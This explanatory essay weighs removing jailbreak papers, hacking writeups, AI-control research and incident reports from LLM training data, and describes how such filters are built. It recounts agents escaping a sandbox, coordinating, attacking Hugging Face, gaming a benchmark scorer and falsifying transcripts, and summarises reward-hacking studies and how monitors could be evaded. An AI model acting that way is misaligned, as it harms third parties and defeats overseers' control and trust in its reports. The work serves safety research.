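# Removing jailbreak papers, hacking writeups and AI-control research from training data: what it would hide from a model and what it would cost defenders

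## The proposal and the training stages it concerns

A large language model gets most of its knowledge from text that its developer gathers, largely from the web. Developers usually remove some documents or passages before training a model on this text, which is called data filtering. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, lists near-duplicates, personal data and not-safe-for-work content among the things its developer removed, and mentions filters for more specific harms as future work. Since 2023, a number of people in AI safety have suggested also filtering out writing about how people attack AI systems and how people control them.

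A developer preparing a new web crawl for training has to decide whether to keep papers on tricking chatbots into misbehaving, worked solutions to hacking exercises, and research on how to contain a model that may be working against its operators. A model trained on these texts may learn a fair amount about its own weak points and the checks around it. Removing them keeps that information from the model, but also makes it less useful to people who would have used it to find and repair weak points.

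Nobody appears to have published an experiment that removes exactly these texts. Most of the evidence on whether the idea works comes from related cases, especially in biology.

### The texts in question

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its developers trained it not to do. Jailbreak papers describe types of jailbreaks, report how often they succeed against particular models, and often propose a defence. These papers are dual-use because they can help people attack models or make them more resistant to attack.

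In a capture-the-flag (CTF) exercise, players break into a practice system to find a hidden string, the flag. A CTF writeup is a player's published solution, usually explained step by step. Most writeups are about ordinary software, not AI. They matter here because ordinary software also restricts and records what an AI agent does, through sandboxes, permissions and logs. Kyle O'Brien, a researcher who trains models from scratch to study safety, argues that a model with less cyber knowledge should be easier to control because so many proposed control measures rely on computer security.

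AI-control research aims to keep an AI system from doing serious harm even if it is trying to. In 2023, Greenblatt and colleagues designed an early set of protocols meant to work even if a language model deliberately tries to subvert them. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), people are now applying control techniques to agents already in operation. A control paper has to explain what the overseers check and where the checks are expected to fail, or other researchers can't evaluate it.

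AI-security literature is a convenient name for all of this, though it isn't always clear what belongs in it. O'Brien points out that, without filtering, future models will train on the detailed post-mortems of the 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. He says it is unclear how much that would help a misaligned model. A developer worried about jailbreak papers, CTF writeups or control research would presumably worry about post-mortems too, though they are only loosely control research and don't fit the other two categories.

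### Where a text can reach a model

Pretraining comes first and is by far the largest stage. The model learns to predict a vast body of text and so picks up broad knowledge. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), it uses billions or trillions of examples and tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and takes weeks or months. The result is a base model. Filtering proposals mostly concern this stage, and they call for acting early because a developer who regrets including a document can't cheaply rerun pretraining without it.

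Mid-training is a shorter run on selected data. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that the term has no standard definition and uses it for any phase between pretraining and post-training, typically with less data than the former and more than the latter. Developers use it to strengthen particular skills, such as mathematics, coding, reasoning and handling long inputs (Tu, Zhang and colleagues, *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training*, 2025). According to *ReMiT* (2026), the data mixture shifts from general web text towards code, science and worked reasoning, while the learning rate (how far each example moves the model's weights) falls from a plateau to nearly zero, which helps stabilise the new behaviour.

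Filtering is awkward at the mid-training stage because the mixture favours careful technical text, which includes good CTF writeups and machine-learning papers. A developer who filters the web crawl but assembles the mid-training set separately could put back much of what the filter removed.

Post-training turns the base model into something people can use. It includes supervised fine-tuning, where the model imitates chosen examples, and reinforcement learning, where it gets rewards for good outputs. Post-training is getting hard to distinguish from mid-training. O'Brien reports hearing this from the former post-training lead of Olmo, a family of open models. He also has the impression that a meaningful part of Olmo's mid-training data already resembles the final fine-tuning mix.

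At this stage, a model can also learn the material without training on the original documents. In distillation, a student model trains on the outputs of a stronger teacher model, so a teacher trained on the AI-security literature could pass some of it on. Another route is reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as capture-the-flag (CTF) exercises. A model trained on enough of these exercises may not need the writeups.

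At run time, after training has ended, a prompt, file or search tool can give the model a text that its weights never absorbed. This is in-context access. OpenAI documents one crawler, GPTBot, that collects training data and another, ChatGPT-User, that fetches pages during use, as Ben Millwood records in *Keeping content out of AI training datasets*. A page missing from the model's weights can therefore still be available through search. In biology, O'Brien and his co-authors found that filtering did not stop their models from using dangerous information once someone put it in the prompt.

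A model with internet access may still be able to fetch the removed documents at run time, which limits what a filter can do, but filtering is still useful. A developer can question a model, or test whether it misbehaves when given the chance, without connecting it to the internet. Fetching a document also leaves a trace in the logs that a monitor can check, unlike drawing on knowledge already in the weights.

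### Filtering, unlearning and refusal training

Developers' other methods for dealing with unwanted knowledge act on a model that has already learned it. Refusal training, a part of post-training, teaches a model to decline certain requests. But the knowledge stays in the weights, as O'Brien stresses, and anyone who can fine-tune the model can remove the refusals.

Unlearning tries to go further and change the weights so that the model no longer shows the knowledge. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, a post from the AI company Anthropic, describe two main families of method. One runs training in reverse on the unwanted text, so that the model gets worse at predicting it. The other tries to find and disrupt the part of the network that holds the knowledge. Neither is reliable, because testers can often bring the knowledge back,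 or the model's useful abilities suffer too. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on models' inner workings, also warns that unlearning may suppress a behaviour without removing the underlying knowledge.

Filtering keeps a model from learning the material in the first place, so there is nothing to suppress later. In the best-known demonstration, O'Brien's team trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on a full corpus and some on a corpus without text relevant to biological weapons. The filtered models scored close to chance on questions about that material. Even after the team trained them on 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of it, they performed well below the unfiltered model. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) accordingly describes curating and filtering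 training data as the safeguard that is currently hardest to remove after release.

All of this concerns a person who downloads a model and tampers with it to get at its knowledge. The worry about AI-security literature is partly the same, since a user might ask a model for help in attacking another model. But the model itself might also use what it has read about monitors to evade them. Refusal training does little to prevent that, because there is no request for the model to refuse. The argument for filtering over refusal training is therefore, if anything, stronger here than in biology, though the evidence is weaker because nobody has run the equivalent test.

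### Where the proposal came from

In *The case for removing AI alignment and ML from the training dataset*, the AI researcher Beren Millidge (2023) considered what a deceptive model would have to know. Such a model would have acquired a goal of its own during training and would behave well only because training rewards good behaviour. Millidge argued that, to keep up the deception, it would need to know that it is a model in training, how the training algorithm works, and probably something about its own architecture. It would also need to know that a less constrained deployment period will follow, and what its overseers encourage and look out for.

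A second list covers what a model needs to know to deceive people who are actively testing for deception. It has to know that its goals differ from its makers' and that they would probably shut it down or thwart it if they found out. It also has to recognise that it is likely being tested, know what nice behaviour looks like, and tell when deployment is real. If its overseers use interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal workings, it has to know that these tools exist and roughly how they work.

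Only some of these items depend on specialist literature. A model can learn that it is an AI from ordinary news, or because its developer says so in post-training. A commenter on the LessWrong version of Millidge's post observed that ChatGPT would readily describe itself as a language model trained by OpenAI, yet denied that reinforcement learning from human feedback was part of its training. The commenter wondered whether OpenAI had done this on purpose, but nobody in the thread could settle the question. The example suggests that a model's picture of itself comes partly from post-training, which a filter on the web crawl does not affect. The specialist texts mostly add the items at the end of each list, which cover what the overseers look for and how their instruments work.

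Millidge's simplest version of the filter, which he called the "sledgehammer approach", removes all of LessWrong, the Alignment Forum and similar sites, along with the machine-learning papers on the preprint server arXiv. He guessed that the two forums and the arXiv papers hold about 80% of the material the filter is meant to remove, but he offered no measurement. One commenter thought removing whole sites was too crude to do much good and suggested having a language model search for narrow topics, such as how people will test AIs for deception. Millidge agreed that the filter could be much more targeted.

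He also raised four objections to his own idea. He accepted one as fair: AI models may have to help with alignment research, and a model that has never read any will be a poor assistant. He proposed that the developer train a model without the literature, test it with whatever tools exist, and only then fine-tune a research assistant on the missing texts, under close watch. Exact protocols for evaluation and for red-teaming (testing a system by attacking it) would stay hidden even from the assistant. This plan depends heavily on the tests before fine-tuning. It makes more sense if the model's ignorance makes those tests trustworthy, since a model that knows little about tests should be worse at gaming them. If the tests could certify a model as safe on their own, the developer would hardly need the filter.

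Two more objections concern lost quality: research papers may improve a model's general reasoning, and developers are running short of good text. Millidge replied that the forums are a tiny fraction of a corpus of trillions of tokens, and that developers already discard good material for legal reasons. This reply works for the forums but less well for the machine-learning papers, which the sledgehammer would also remove. Millidge wrote that a serious loss would surprise him, but he was referring only to the forums.

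The remaining objection is that a filter will miss some material and a superintelligent system will infer what was removed. Millidge acknowledged that this may be true but still favoured filtering, even if it worked imperfectly, because it takes few resources and the possible gain is large.

A short post on the Effective Altruism Forum made a similar case for cybersecurity the same year. It proposed that developers exclude material on known software vulnerabilities, techniques for exploiting them, protections against those techniques, and security tools from training data. The post argued that a small classifier could find such text, and that a filter could miss some of it and still work because models at the time needed so many examples to learn anything. It also argued that most legitimate users would not miss the knowledge and that professionals who need it could train narrow models. It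 said filtering should reduce both misuse and the danger from misaligned models, but did not claim that it would solve alignment or restrain a superintelligence.

The assumption about users has become less accurate. By 2026, according to the Singapore Consensus, new cyber capabilities had increased the number of real-world vulnerabilities found in some critical software by more than 1,000%. Defenders can patch the vulnerabilities they find, so they now lose a substantial benefit if a model lacks security knowledge. O'Brien would like to see the experiment done, but thinks it could plausibly be difficult to remove offensive cyber knowledge without hurting ordinary software engineering.

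Neither 2023 post discusses jailbreak papers, but the same reasoning applies to them, since they document where a model's own safety training fails.

In *Should we exclude alignment research from AI training*, Millwood suggested that researchers may want the option of discussing AIs "out of their earshot". He listed ways to do this: blocking crawlers, showing some posts only to logged-in readers, and making wider use of canary strings, which are unique markers that let developers find a document and leave it out. He held no strong view on whether anyone should do this. Authors can only ask for their work to be excluded, so the decision falls mainly to developers. In a companion post, Millwood relayed reports that Claude and a base version of GPT-4 had learned the canary string of a well-known benchmark, which suggests that the marker had not kept the marked text out.

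At least one developer has suggested this in print. Chen and colleagues, whose experiment concerned weapons knowledge, end their paper by suggesting that a filter might also remove AI research papers that describe effective strategies for scheming, deception or sabotage. They hope this would make models both less capable of such behaviour and less inclined to it.

Those are separate hopes, and the nearest experiment tested only models' inclination to misbehave, not whether filtering left them knowing less about oversight, which is what Millidge cared about. Tice and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on corpora with varying amounts of text about AI behaviour. According to O'Brien, who worked on the study, removing almost all discussion of AI modestly improved results on a simple test of misaligned behaviour. Adding synthetic documents about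 well-behaved AI helped far more, cutting the misalignment score from 45% to 9%. One of the team wrote on LessWrong that they did not expect to recommend filtering, because a model that had read little about AI misalignment would understand AI less well and be less useful for alignment research or advising policymakers.

### What the decision turns on

A developer deciding whether to filter its web crawl has to weigh how much less the model would know about its own weaknesses and the checks on it against how much help defenders would lose when they use the same model to find flaws, test systems or improve those checks. The estimate of what the model wouldn't know has to account for what it would still learn from news, code and its own post-training. A wider filter increases both losses, and the case for filtering depends on the model's loss of knowledge growing much faster than the defenders'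 loss of help.

The third is how soon the model regains the knowledge, whether by inference, practice or looking it up. This depends on where the model is running. An agent with open web access may need one search. A model answering questions in a closed test has to work everything out from what it already knows, and how long that takes depends on how capable it is.

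## What jailbreak papers, hacking writeups and control research could teach a model about itself

Millidge listed what a model would have to know in order to deceive its overseers. Getting from those lists to a filter on jailbreak papers, CTF writeups and control research takes four premises:

1. The texts carry information that a model could use about its own weaknesses or about the oversight it is under.
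2. Training on the texts puts that information into the model's weights.
3. The model could not easily get the information elsewhere.
4. A model without the information is easier to oversee.

Each of the four premises can be partly true, and one weak premise limits the benefit of removal however strong the others are. If a model learned a great deal about its monitors from these texts but could learn the same things from a newspaper, removing the texts would achieve very little.

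### Jailbreak papers

Most of the models tested in a jailbreak paper will be out of date by the time a new model trains on the paper. The new model probably shares some of the weaknesses the paper describes, because developers build and train their models in similar ways. A developer can train the new model against the published examples, but it may still be vulnerable to other jailbreaks of the same type.

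It is less obvious what the model would do with this information. It doesn't need to jailbreak itself, because if it is inclined to do something its safety training discourages, it can just do it. The knowledge becomes useful when a second model can block its actions. OpenAI's coding tool, for example, has a mode in which another model reviews risky actions before they go ahead. If the reviewer is the same kind of model, a jailbreak paper also describes the reviewer's weaknesses and so counts as information about oversight, though this is an argument rather than a finding.

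### CTF writeups, intrusion skill and spoiled tests

CTF writeups can teach a model how to break into the kinds of systems that contain it.

In July 2026, agents in an internal OpenAI hacking test escaped their sandbox, coordinated through an improvised message board and broke into Hugging Face's production systems. About 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents on the board took part in the attack.

OpenAI reports that the agents got out through a previously unknown flaw in a server that supplied them with software packages. They can't have learned of that flaw from a writeup, so they must have used more general skill. Writeups may have contributed to that skill, but so may manuals, source code and reinforcement learning on hacking tasks. The outside investigators, two from the evaluation organisation METR and one from the AI-control organisation Redwood Research, had no mandate to ask how the behaviour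 arose in training. The incident is good evidence that intrusion skill can defeat containment, but it is not evidence that removing writeups would have reduced that skill by much.

Another reason to exclude writeups, even for a trustworthy model, is that they can distort tests of its abilities. Developers use hacking exercises to measure what a model can do, and OpenAI uses the results to decide what safeguards a model needs before release. If the model trained on the solution to an exercise, a high score may reflect memory rather than skill. O'Brien notes that a base model, given the opening of a text from its training data, can sometimes reproduce the rest word for word, and that larger models may memorise a larger share of their training data. The problem could get worse as models grow.

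No study cited here covers CTF writeups specifically, but the incident is a related case. Agents in several of OpenAI's test runs inferred that Hugging Face might host solutions to their exercises, and some asked on the message board for public material about the tests. A model trained on the right writeups would already have what these agents were searching for at run time.

A spoiled test may lead the developer to lock down a model that is less capable than it looks, or lead a defender to trust the model with unfamiliar software it can't handle. To prevent this, developers need to filter out only the writeups of exercises that someone still uses as tests. They can also write new exercises and keep them private. Even a developer who rejects the rest of the case for filtering has good reason to do one or the other.

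### Control research and the facts of one deployment

Control papers describe the kinds of checks a model may meet, such as monitors that read its output and limits on what it can access. In chain-of-thought monitoring, overseers read the reasoning a model writes before it acts. Tice and colleagues mostly favour adding text over removing it, but in *Alignment Pretraining* they suggest that filtering may remain important for detailed discussions of these monitoring techniques, which could help a model infer when someone is observing its reasoning.

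One objection is that this knowledge is too general to be much use. To get past a check, a model needs facts about its own deployment, such as which outputs people review, how suspicious an output must be to raise an alarm, and whether the current task is a test. Developers rarely publish such facts, and a model can't determine whether it is in a planted test just from having read about them.

The reply is that a model can use general knowledge to decide what to look for and what to guess. The Hugging Face incident supports both the objection and the reply. The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which a model proves that it has exploited software by retrieving a flag. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that the agents soon had a way to produce the flags without doing the exercises.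 But the agents had concluded from the ExploitGym paper that the scorer would also read their transcripts to check that they had obtained the flags in the intended way. OpenAI had not implemented that check, so the agents could have submitted their flags and passed.

A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, pointed out that the benchmark's public code includes such a check. So the agents' conclusion about the benchmark was reasonable, but they were wrong about the deployment they were in.

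Information about oversight can make a model harder to control even when it is wrong, and the mistake here had large effects. At least 20% of the agents that Wijk and colleagues studied expressed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. About 7% of the transcripts contained falsified passages, which were small in the cases the investigators saw. The attack on Hugging Face itself seems to have grown mainly out of attempts to learn how the scorer worked.

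Without the ExploitGym paper, the agents might have cheated quietly and left Hugging Face alone, though accurate knowledge of the scorer might also have led them to do the same. A pretraining filter probably wouldn't have helped, because the paper came out only in May 2026. The agents more likely read it, or task instructions that suggested the same thing, while they were running.

### Incident reports

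Facts about one deployment do get published when something goes wrong. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) says that OpenAI's report on the incident has 37 pages and the METR and Redwood analysis has 91. Unlike a control paper, these documents describe the safeguards that a named company actually had, how agents got around them, and which early alerts staff saw but did not understand. OpenAI also describes its fixes, including the kinds of detection it is adding, how fast it wants an alert to reach a person, and when staff should pause a run.

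Other companies need this information, and so does anyone trying to judge whether OpenAI's response is adequate. Control papers leave it out, so O'Brien's remark that future models will train on these post-mortems unless someone filters them is a stronger point than the same remark would be about another control paper.

Some details will soon be out of date because OpenAI is replacing many of the safeguards that failed. The description of the new safeguards will stay accurate for longer. The accounts of how staff interpreted the early alerts may stay accurate the longest, because organisations change their habits more slowly than their software.

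The LessWrong post *We need a global training cutoff of April 2026* proposes the much broader remedy of not training on anything causally downstream of the attack. Its author worries that later models will know that a warning shot occurred, see how people reacted, have an example of many agents coordinating, and scheme to avoid detection next time.

The first worry is hard to address with a filter, because newspapers covered the incident and the reaction to it. A filter broad enough to catch all that coverage would remove a large part of recent public discussion of AI, and a strict cutoff would also remove everything else since April. The second worry is more specific, but agents didn't need an example to start coordinating. They were already leaving each other notes in May, and OpenAI believes the behaviour generalised from training with a tool that rewarded collaboration between agents.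 A written account would save a later model from having to come up with the idea, but that matters less if the idea isn't very hard to come up with, as this evidence suggests.

Filtering out only the technical reports is more defensible. They are few and easy to identify, and they contain most of the operational detail. Removing them would take little general knowledge from the model, but it would make the model worse at helping security teams learn from past incidents.

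### Does training on a few papers leave a trace?

The second premise is open to doubt. Models learn from the text they are trained on, but the AI-security literature is a tiny part of a corpus of trillions of tokens, and a model may retain little of it. Millidge argued that removing the alignment forums would barely affect a model's capabilities because they are so small. A critic could reply that forums too small to affect what a model can do may also be too small to teach it much about oversight.

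But these two claims are compatible, because general ability draws on the whole corpus, while knowledge of a narrow subject depends on the few documents that cover it. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien et al., 2025) supports this in biology, where removing text on a narrow subject left the models ignorant of it.

*Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2025), a weblog post, gives a more direct hint about alignment research. It reproduces a passage, apparently from an Anthropic paper of the same year, in which the researchers report evidence that data from earlier alignment papers, two of which they name, influenced their model's behaviour in some evaluations. This suggests that a small number of publications, together with whatever data circulated with them, can detectably affect how a large model behaves.

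The passage suggests that tests other than CTF exercises are also at risk, though it doesn't show that the model learned anything it could use against its overseers. When researchers publish an alignment test with its transcripts, a later model may respond to a similar test partly based on what it has read about the first.

### What else would teach it the same things

Leaving aside whether a capable model could work out the knowledge itself, the third premise is weakest for jailbreaks, because developers deliberately include them in safety training. The post-training mixture in *Alignment Pretraining*, which follows the recipe of the open Olmo models, includes 150,000 safety examples from three datasets, one of which is WildJailbreak. Its later preference-training stage has another 26,000 safety examples from the same sources. A developer who wants a model to recognise jailbreak attempts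 has to show it some. Such examples presumably teach a model what an attempt looks like more than why it works, so filtering out papers would still withhold the analysis and the comparisons of which methods succeed, but it would hide less than the removal of a whole literature suggests.

Models can learn intrusion skills from many sources too. Control research supports the third premise best, because detailed discussion of how monitors fail is uncommon outside specialist writing. But a filter that targets papers would still miss some of this material. For example, the ExploitGym scorer's check was in a code repository, and developers usually want to train on code.

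Developers' own safety material is another source. After the incident, OpenAI said it would expand the alignment data in pretraining, including text on unauthorised access and on the boundaries a model should respect. Its pretraining plan filters only synthetic data that could introduce or reinforce misaligned behaviour. None of this is meant to keep the model ignorant of oversight, and some of it probably teaches the model about oversight, since it is hard to train an agent to respect a boundary without telling it that the boundary exists.

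### Kerckhoffs's principle

In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy captures the system. Only the key, which is easy to change, has to stay secret. Security engineers now widely apply the same principle to other safeguards, which should hold even when the attacker knows their design. By this standard, a monitor is bad if it works only on models that haven't read about monitors. Worse, a developer who relies on a model not knowing about monitors may not notice when it learns about them.

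This is a serious objection to the fourth premise, even if ignorance helps. The usual reply is that the principle rules out depending on secrecy but allows it as an extra layer. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* takes roughly this view of a related problem, in which an attacker plants hidden behaviour in a model through its training data. It suggests that AI companies should perhaps keep some details of their audits private if attackers who can practise against those audits turn out to have a very strong advantage.

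A single model that has read a control paper may not be able to practise against the monitor it will face, but many agents working together have a better chance. In the Hugging Face incident, some agents put their own tasks at risk by running experiments to gather information about the scorer for the others. Keeping a check secret gives less protection when the attacker can keep trying after many failures.

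Kerckhoffs's distinction between the design and the key is more useful here than the rule alone. In AI control, the closest thing to a key is the facts about a particular deployment, such as which transcripts a person will read and which tasks are planted tests. A developer can assume that the model knows the general design and still keep these facts out of its training data. On this reading, the principle supports filtering incident reports and internal documents more than it supports filtering published control research.

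A data filter also avoids part of the usual harm of secrecy. Outside experts can't look for flaws in a safeguard if a company hides its design, but people can still read and criticise a control paper after a developer removes it from a training set. Removing the paper does leave the model less informed and less useful to people who want its help with the subject.

The analogy with ciphers is also imperfect because a good cipher can withstand an attacker who knows everything except the key, and nobody has shown that today's methods of overseeing AI are similarly robust. Until they are, developers will rely partly on what models don't know or don't think about for safety, whether they intend to or not.

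In the incident, for example, the agents worked hard to falsify the record of their actions, but Wijk and colleagues found that they didn't seem interested in manipulating their written reasoning, even though a scorer with the full transcript could have read that too. Investigators therefore found quite explicit plans to deceive the scorer. OpenAI says that the reasoning monitor it now runs would have caught the early activity and alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That kind of monitoring works much better if agents keep writing down their plans.

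Wijk and colleagues aren't sure why the agents left their reasoning alone. OpenAI tries not to train on chains of thought, which may have made the agents unconcerned about scorers reading them, or the agents may have taken the idea from the ExploitGym paper or other background knowledge. So we can't attribute the example to missing literature. But it supports the fourth premise in a general way, because a gap in what the agents considered made them easier to investigate. Wijk and colleagues have now described that gap publicly, so later models could read about it.

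Developers should probably test oversight against a model that knows how the oversight works, and treat any ignorance in the deployed model as a margin of safety. If the oversight fails that test, filtering the training data may delay a failure in deployment, but it shouldn't reassure the developer much.

### Knowledge and disposition

People who favour filtering sometimes cite experiments in which text about misbehaving AI made models misbehave more. Those experiments concern what a model is inclined to do, whereas the four premises concern what it knows. A model can know every published monitoring technique without being inclined to evade any of them, and bad intentions don't require any knowledge of monitors.

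In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (2025), Hu, Wright and colleagues studied reward hacking, which means getting a high reward in a way that violates the intent of the request. They had a model write two sets of documents about Anthropic's model Claude, one describing a fictional world in which Claude often reward hacks and the other a world in which it never does. The documents discussed the behaviour without demonstrating it. The researchers then continued training several pretrained models on one set or the other and gave them tasks with some temptation to cheat.

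Before this training, the largest model in their series reward hacked in 4.7% of responses. The rate rose to 9.1% after training on the documents in which Claude cheats and fell to 3.5% after training on those in which it never does. Most of the smaller models moved in the same directions, with an exception for each set of documents. But the documents in which Claude never cheats also made the largest model reason more often about maximising its reward, from 0.5% of responses to 2.2%. The researchers think this is because some of those documents explain that following the user's intent is the best way to earn reward. A text that discourages a behaviour can apparently still make a model reason more often about the idea behind it.

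Realistic post-training removed nearly all of the most harmful effects, such as attempts to overwrite the tests that graded the model's code, but some milder effects persisted in weaker form. Hu and colleagues present the work as preliminary. They used about 150 million tokens of documents in which Claude cheats, all placed at the end of pretraining, which makes the message far more prominent than it would be in a web crawl. They see no immediate safety concern for models at the time.

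In the code-grading task, every model saw the code that would grade its answer, including comments describing the flaw in it, so all of them had the information they needed to cheat. They tried to cheat in 0.09% of cases after the documents in which Claude cheats, and in 0.02% without them. The experiment therefore measures willingness to exploit a known weakness in oversight, and can't show what happens when a model doesn't know the weakness.

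*Alignment Pretraining* is closer to the filtering proposal, because Tice and colleagues trained their models from scratch and removed text from the start. They trained each model on 500 billion tokens in pretraining and 50 billion in mid-training. For the filtered model, they used a list of blocked terms to find general discussion of AI and negative portrayals of intelligent non-human characters, such as HAL 9000. The list flagged 9.3% of the pretraining data and 7.9% of the mid-training data, and they replaced the flagged documents with others from the same corpus. They trained two further models on the unfiltered data plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, that showed AIs behaving either badly or well in high-stakes situations.

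The test consisted of 4,174 short scenarios, each with one aligned and one misaligned option. The synthetic documents covered situations similar to 2,671 of them. The team held back the rest to see whether any effect carried over.

| Training data | Misaligned choices, questions with matching documents | Misaligned choices, held-back questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| AI discussion filtered out | 31% | 22% |
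| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Filtering lowered the rate of misaligned answers on the held-back questions from 40% to 22%, which isn't trivial but looks modest next to the 9% with positive documents. Adding filtering to the positive documents gave results comparable to using those documents alone. The advantage of the positive documents also persisted after post-training. With a system prompt asking for helpful, harmless and honest behaviour, the unfiltered model chose the misaligned option 34% of the time and the model with positive documents 9%. A developer who cares only about disposition therefore has little reason to filter. Filtering reduced general ability very little, with an average of 48% against 49% on seven standard benchmarks, but none of them tests security work.

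Like the code-grading task, these scenarios give the model everything it needs to answer, because the question describes the situation and both possible actions, and the model only has to pick one. A model that had never heard of monitoring could get a perfect score, and so could an expert on evading monitors, particularly one that recognised the test and chose its answers accordingly. The filter also removed discussion of AI in bulk, from science fiction to safety research, rather than targeting oversight, and the authors describe it as preserving basic knowledge of AI.

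The results do bear on a different worry about filtering, that an ignorant model may be harder to teach. After the Hugging Face incident, the software developer Simon Willison wondered how anyone could train a model not to hack aggressively if it didn't know how to hack. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) raises a similar concern, that a model may need some knowledge of a subject to refuse requests about it. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, developers could still train the filtered models in that study to behave as intended. This is encouraging, though the study did not remove writing about AI oversight or attacks on AI.

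Tice and colleagues give the worry more weight. Many of their positive documents show an AI considering a misaligned action and deciding against it, while the filtered model's training data contained hardly any examples of AI in high-stakes situations. They think this partly explains why adding text worked better than removing it. They suggest that in some cases developers add positive examples, put existing discussion of misalignment into a better context, and filter only the most harmful material. But a convincing story about an AI that declines to evade its monitor has to mention the monitor. It probably doesn't have to explain how the monitor works, so a filter could keep stories that mention monitors and remove text that explains how they work.

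Testing the premises properly would require a measure of what a model knows about its oversight, separate from how it behaves. A commenter on *The case for removing alignment and ML research from the training dataset* proposed a benchmark of how much a model knows about alignment, and Millidge agreed that it would be valuable. With such a benchmark, a developer could train one model with the control literature and one without, check that their knowledge differed, and see whether the less informed model was worse at getting past a monitor.

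## How training-data filters work and how precisely they cut

A developer who wants to train one model with the control literature and one without it needs a filter that can find that literature among hundreds of millions of web documents. Nobody appears to have published such a filter. But researchers have described filters for biology, weapons and medicine in enough detail to suggest how a developer might build one for AI-security texts, and where it would probably make mistakes.

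### Building a filter

The developer first decides what to remove and collects examples of it. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien et al.) took both from WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge related to biological, chemical and cyber weapons, which researchers use as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. WMDP also comes with 24,453 papers on the kind of biology it tests and 66,360 on general biology. The general papers matter because a classifier trained only on virology and sports reports will learn to flag all of biology.

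No such collection seems to exist for jailbreak papers or control research. A developer could gather the target papers fairly quickly from conference proceedings and a few websites. The near misses would take longer to gather because they include ordinary papers on software monitoring, fraud detection and model evaluation, and someone has to decide which to keep.

Nearly all the WMDP examples are scientific papers, but the same facts also appear in lectures, articles and exam questions on the web. O'Brien's team therefore had language models rewrite papers in those forms and label about 75,000 web documents.

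Searching a corpus with a blocklist takes the least computation. The team had a language model extract distinctive terms from 15,231 of the target papers, then asked it whether each term, on its own, was relevant to biological risk. They kept a term only if the target papers accounted for at least 40% of its appearances in the labelled papers. The final list has 6,178 terms, many of them names of viruses, cells or laboratory materials. Documents with two or more of these terms go on to the next stage. The rest, over 90% of the corpus, go straight into the training set.

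AI-security writing has fewer distinctive terms. "Monitor", "sandbox", "injection" and "exploit" all have ordinary uses in software, and "jailbreak" referred to phones long before it referred to chatbots. A word list for AI security should flag fewer documents than Tice and colleagues' list for AI in general, which flagged 9.3%, but it would still catch a lot of ordinary technical writing.

The next stage is a classifier, in this case a small language model that the team trained on 198,184 labelled documents. It scores each part of a document from 0 to 1, and one high-scoring part is enough to remove the whole document.

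The developer must also choose the score at which removal starts. A low threshold raises the filter's recall, the share of targets it catches, but usually lowers its precision, the share of removed documents that really are targets. O'Brien's team chose a very low threshold of 0.0105, which removed 4.96% of the mid-training documents, compared with 2.02% at a threshold of 0.5.

Finally, the developer has to replace the removed text. A biology filter leaves less science in the corpus, so the team added documents that the blocklist had flagged but the classifier had cleared. O'Brien has since called this choice subtle but important, because the extra general biology prevented most of the damage to harmless biology knowledge. For AI-security texts, the natural replacement would be more writing on ordinary defensive security. Using random web pages instead would probably reduce the model's security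 capability more than necessary.

The team also had a language model rewrite the target papers with errors in them, then trained filtered models on the results. They hoped the missing knowledge would be harder to restore in a model trained on errors than in one that simply lacked the information. They found no convincing benefit over filtering alone, and training on the false papers often raised the filtered models' scores on the biology test. They suspect the false papers still familiarised the models with the subject, which made guessing easier. A developer that planted false descriptions of its own monitors would probably have similar problems.

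Running both filtering stages over the whole corpus took about a day and a half on 80 high-end chips. The full pipeline added less than 1% to the computation needed to train one model.

### Eight borderline documents

Suppose a developer's rule is to remove any document that explains, in enough detail to act on, how to get past a model's safety training, how to break out of the kind of system that contains an AI agent, or how a method of overseeing AI can fail. The table applies this rule to eight invented documents. Others could reasonably decide some of them differently.

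| Invented document | Decision | Why it is hard |
|---|---|---|
| Patch note saying that a new version of a sandbox stops programs from writing outside their own folder | Keep | It reveals a flaw in older versions, which some developers still run |
| University course on prompt injection, where someone hides instructions in text that a model will read | Keep the lectures, remove the exercises | Anyone who builds agents should know about the risk, but the exercises teach students to exploit it |
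| News story about a jailbreak that quotes the prompt | Keep the story, remove the quotation | The two are in the same document |
| Manual for a library that monitors AI agents | Remove | Engineers need it to set up monitoring, but it also lists what the default settings fail to record |
| Writeup of a ten-year-old CTF puzzle about a weak cipher | Keep | It belongs to one of the three literatures but has little to do with containing an AI |
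| Code repository for a hacking benchmark, including its scorer | Remove the scorer | The other files are mostly ordinary code that the developer wants |
| Forum thread where people swap ways to stop a chatbot refusing | Remove | It is in everyday language, so a blocklist may miss it |
| Policy brief that summarises control research for legislators | Keep | It tells a model which kinds of checks exist |

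The forum thread is hard to find, which a better classifier would help with, but deciding what to do with it is easy. Deciding whether to keep the monitoring manual is harder, and a better classifier would not help, because the same sentence about an unrecorded action can help an engineer fix the gap or an agent exploit it. The developer has to weigh the benefit to engineers against the risk from agents, and a developer who sells coding assistants to security teams may well keep the manual.

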